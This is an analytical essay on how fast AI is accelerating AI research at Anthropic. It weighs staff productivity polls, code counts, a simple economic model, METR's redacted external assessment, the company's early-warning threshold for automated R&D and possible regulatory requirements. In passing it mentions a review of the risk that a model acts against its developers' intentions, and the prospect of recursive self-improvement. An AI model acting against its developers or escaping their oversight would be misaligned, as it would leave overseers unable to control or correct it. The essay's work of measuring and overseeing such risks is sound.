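In March 2026, Anthropic polled a larger group, asking 130 employees from its research teams to estimate how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview compared with having no AI, on the kinds of projects they would have been working on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Restricting the question to those kinds of projects was an improvement because it excludes work that people take on only because AI makes it quick. In the Anthropic Institute's *When AI builds itself*, the company says it expects the true gain was somewhat lower. Asking 130 people instead of 16 reduces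 the random error in the median but does not remove a bias they all share.

According to a count in the essay, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day into Anthropic's shared code in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the merged code. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures quantity and not quality.

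A standard economic model gives some idea of what eight times as much code would mean for research. Suppose that researchers used to spend half their time on code, that AI speeds up only that half, and that they divide their time so as to get the most research done. Their output is then

(½Cʳ + ½Nʳ)^(1/r),

where C is the amount of code and N the amount of other work, each compared with its level before AI. The number r is higher when code is a better substitute for other work, and as r approaches 0 the formula becomes √(C × N). Setting C to 8 gives these results.

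| How well code replaces other work | Speed-up in coding | Share of time spent coding | Speed-up in research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly (r = −1) | 23 times | 17% | 2.7 times |
| Moderately (r near 0) | 8 times | 50% | 2.8 times |
| Well (r = ½) | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.9 times |

The last column barely changes because the eightfold increase in code already reflects how people rearranged their time. If code were a good substitute for other work, researchers would spend more of their time coding, and a smaller speed-up would produce eight times as much code.

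The estimate depends much more on how useful the new code is. AI may use more lines for the same job, and people take on projects they would once have skipped because code now takes less effort to produce. If the new code uses 1.5 times as many lines for the same job, and half of what remains after adjusting for that adds nothing, useful code has grown by a factor of only 8 / (1.5 × 2) ≈ 2.7. The middle row then gives a speed-up of about 1.6. Code for Anthropic's products also contributes little to its research.

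The extra code may be worth less. Demirer and colleagues found in their study of GitHub that more code was a very poor substitute for human effort at the next stage, which corresponds to r = −3. With that value, coding would have had to become about 270 times faster before eight times as much code was worth writing. So either AI research is very different from ordinary software development, or Anthropic's staff are merging a lot of code that they wouldn't have thought worth the effort before.

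Even if every researcher worked 2.8 times as fast, Anthropic's models wouldn't improve 2.8 times as fast, because experiments also need computing power. If labour and computing power matter equally, better methods would arrive about 1.7 times as fast (√2.8). Anthropic could therefore produce eight times as much code while its research moves less than twice as fast.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

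Anthropic said in its August 2026 Risk Report that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). A security blog's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company still rated the risk from automated R&D as low, but with less confidence because its best task-based tests had saturated.

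METR read a private version of the report, which was less reassuring. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just below two. The company thought this figure was more likely too high than too low, but said it was plausible that "we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from other figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

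The public wording was true of a central estimate just below two, but it would have been equally true of an estimate of 1.2. The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at two. Ajeya Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a model reaches this threshold when Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and can plausibly attribute the change to AI. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed this early warning threshold.

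### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR published that review on 5 November along with a much larger study. From 12 August to 29 October, its staff examined Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and AI use, and held about 15 interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models for the work.

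Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a speedup closer to 1.3 or 3 times. AP (2026) summarised this as Anthropic "developing its artificial intelligence systems around twice as quickly" as a year earlier, which leaves out the uncertainty and the restriction to well-specified tasks.

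The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Since October 2025, the scores of the company's models had risen at an estimated 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa notes that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable ways to analyse the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of them fitted about equally well.

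When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. That could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores understated what its models could do, so the later rise looks steeper than it was. It could also mean that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case 1.4 may be too low. An unusually slow stretch before late 2025 would also exaggerate the acceleration.

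METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models didn't explain the change. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, and that other causes had played a large part in late 2025. One interviewee thought hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus. If AI accounts for 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9, AI by itself raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate, which is less than double.

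In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, including estimates of progress in algorithms and details of possible bottlenecks. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert who saw all of it might have reached a different figure. METR's conclusion is therefore partly testimony too, because readers can't check the redacted evidence themselves.

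METR is a fairly good witness by the usual signs. It has published results that disappointed AI enthusiasts, including the slowdown in its first developer trial, so it doesn't always find acceleration. It disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. It also acknowledged that it could lose access in future for criticising redactions. None of this replaces the missing evidence, but it makes the overall conclusion easier to accept than the same conclusion from Anthropic would have been.

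### Twelve times faster at a desk

METR also found newer estimates from informal Slack polls in October, in which Anthropic staff voted with emoji. On average, they said the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence.

*wunan's shortform* quotes a critic who noted that Anthropic staff using Claude Opus 4.5 had already reported a median twofold gain in November 2025, and who suspected that the numbers were inflated.

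| Date | Who answered | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Heavy users of Claude Opus 4.5 | Median 2 times, mean over 3 times |
| March 2026 | 130 research staff, on Mythos Preview | Median about 4 times |
| October 2026 | Staff in Slack polls, on the best internal model | Average about 12 times |

If staff exaggerate by the same factor each time, the growth in these figures is real even though the levels are too high. But the group, the wording and the method changed between polls, so the rise from 2 to 12 is unreliable too. Repeating one questionnaire with the same people would have been far more informative.

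The figure of 12 and METR's estimate of 2 can both be right. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study and saw only the public version, explains why in three steps.

1. A model's ability depends on training compute and on better methods. Since growth in compute hasn't sped up, better methods would have to arrive two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
2. Finding better methods takes labour and experiments. If they are equally important and experiments don't speed up, labour has to increase by the square of that factor, or about four to nine times.
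3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes still more labour, perhaps ten times the original amount.

Cotra is surprised by how well this matches the staff's figure of 12, but cautions that the estimate is very uncertain. The second step depends heavily on the weights given to labour and experiments. If methods have to arrive 2.5 times as fast, labour must increase about sixfold with equal weights, less than fourfold if labour counts for 70% and experiments for 30%, and about 21-fold if those weights are reversed. A twelvefold report isn't absurd under this model, but a wide range of other reports would have passed the same test.

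Cotra concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. On 10 November, the company announced in an amended filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected of future models rather than what it had observed. So the company again based a safety decision on its own experts' judgement, this time towards more caution.

### Whether the insiders deserved more belief

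The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought nobody should have been surprised by METR's finding. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors.) People with inside information had been "shouting from the rooftops" that what they knew pointed to rapid progress. He thought people were wise to make major revisions to their views now, but that needing to do so was a sign they had made a mistake earlier. Among them he included METR, whose team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had itself estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

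Those who had expected less had reason to distrust self-reports after METR's first trial, and outsiders could see only part of the data. Mowshowitz concedes that with released models alone, one could argue for a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change in the rate. The acceleration is clear only when the unreleased models are added. Some outside estimates were fairly close. *My picture of the present in AI*, written shortly before the Mythos announcement, put the speed-up in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.6 times, up from 1.4 at the start of the year.

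Forecasters have since moved towards the insiders' views. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* raised the estimated chance that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. The change followed evidence of what models could do on very large software engineering (SWE) tasks whose results are easy to check. That evidence is a better reason to revise a forecast than the confidence of people at the companies.

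The insiders were right that progress was speeding up, but their numbers would have misled anyone who took them literally. A reader who treated the fourfold gain in the March poll as the pace of progress would have arrived at a figure twice METR's later estimate. Insiders' accounts also differed. In August, Anthropic's official position was "not yet by a factor of 2", while many of its staff were reporting much larger personal gains. The sceptics' error is also smaller than it looks, because METR wouldn't be surprised by a true figure of about 1.3, the top of Greenblatt's range.

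The warnings deserved more weight as a reason to investigate, because they were available months before METR's estimate and starting earlier would have taken few resources. But they were a poor basis for choosing between 1.3 and 2, and Anthropic's threshold depends on that kind of difference.

### What policymakers could require

Better surveys would be the easiest improvement. METR recommends letting respondents give any percentage, or at least adding an option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)". It also recommends larger samples, neutral wording, and a description of how long each person had used the model and with what access. A regulator could also require companies to include people who gave reassuring answers in any follow-up, and to publish the answers from before and after it. Publishing those answers for Opus 4.6 would have taken one sentence: 11 of 16 staff put the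 chance below 50% at first, 15 did so after follow-up, and one never answered directly.

Counts are harder to distort, provided the company chooses them in advance. METR suggests tracking the efficiency of algorithms over time and the money spent on different inputs to AI research. Anthropic already has other measures. In one test, it took 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had gone down an unproductive path, and asked its models what they would have done next. Opus 4.5 beat the human choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview 64%. The Anthropic Institute acknowledges that this isn't a fair contest, since Anthropic picked moments when the human choice could have been better, and another copy of Claude judged the answers. But repeating the test on each new model would still show a trend. A rule could require companies to name such measures in advance and publish every result,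 along with the date staff first got access to each model.

Outside access is the most valuable requirement and the hardest to design. In October, METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed a different danger, that a model might act against its developers' intentions. They worked on *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under different terms from those of the other two projects.

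| METR's work | What METR could use | Anthropic's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the February report | The report, private documents and answers to questions | Could redact or veto, but did neither |
| Review of the August misalignment section | The internal report only | Could redact or veto, but did neither |
| November assessment | Eleven weeks of internal data and interviews | Could redact, and removed most of the key evidence |

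The company made no cuts to the first two texts but redacted the one that drew on its most sensitive data. An unredacted review therefore doesn't prove openness, because the reviewer may have seen little that the company wanted to hide. Partway through the November project, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached a conclusion. A legal right of access would stop a company from withdrawing a question once the work had begun. It could also cover direct tests of unreleased models, which METR neither requested nor received.

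Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other labs how to go faster. The second point is a serious one for anyone who fears a race between AI companies. Still, Anthropic could keep the details from the public and show the full report to officials who are bound to keep it secret. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A standing duty to file the full report with officials would provide the same access more predictably, and would apply to Anthropic's competitors too.

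Any such law would also have to define what it measures. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, asks what should count as AI-driven self-improvement. Even "twice as fast" is ambiguous, because it depends on the baseline. METR compared Anthropic's progress with its average rate from March 2024 to October 2025, while Anthropic's own threshold refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. If progress had been slow for part of those 19 months, it could have doubled by METR's measure without reaching Anthropic's threshold.
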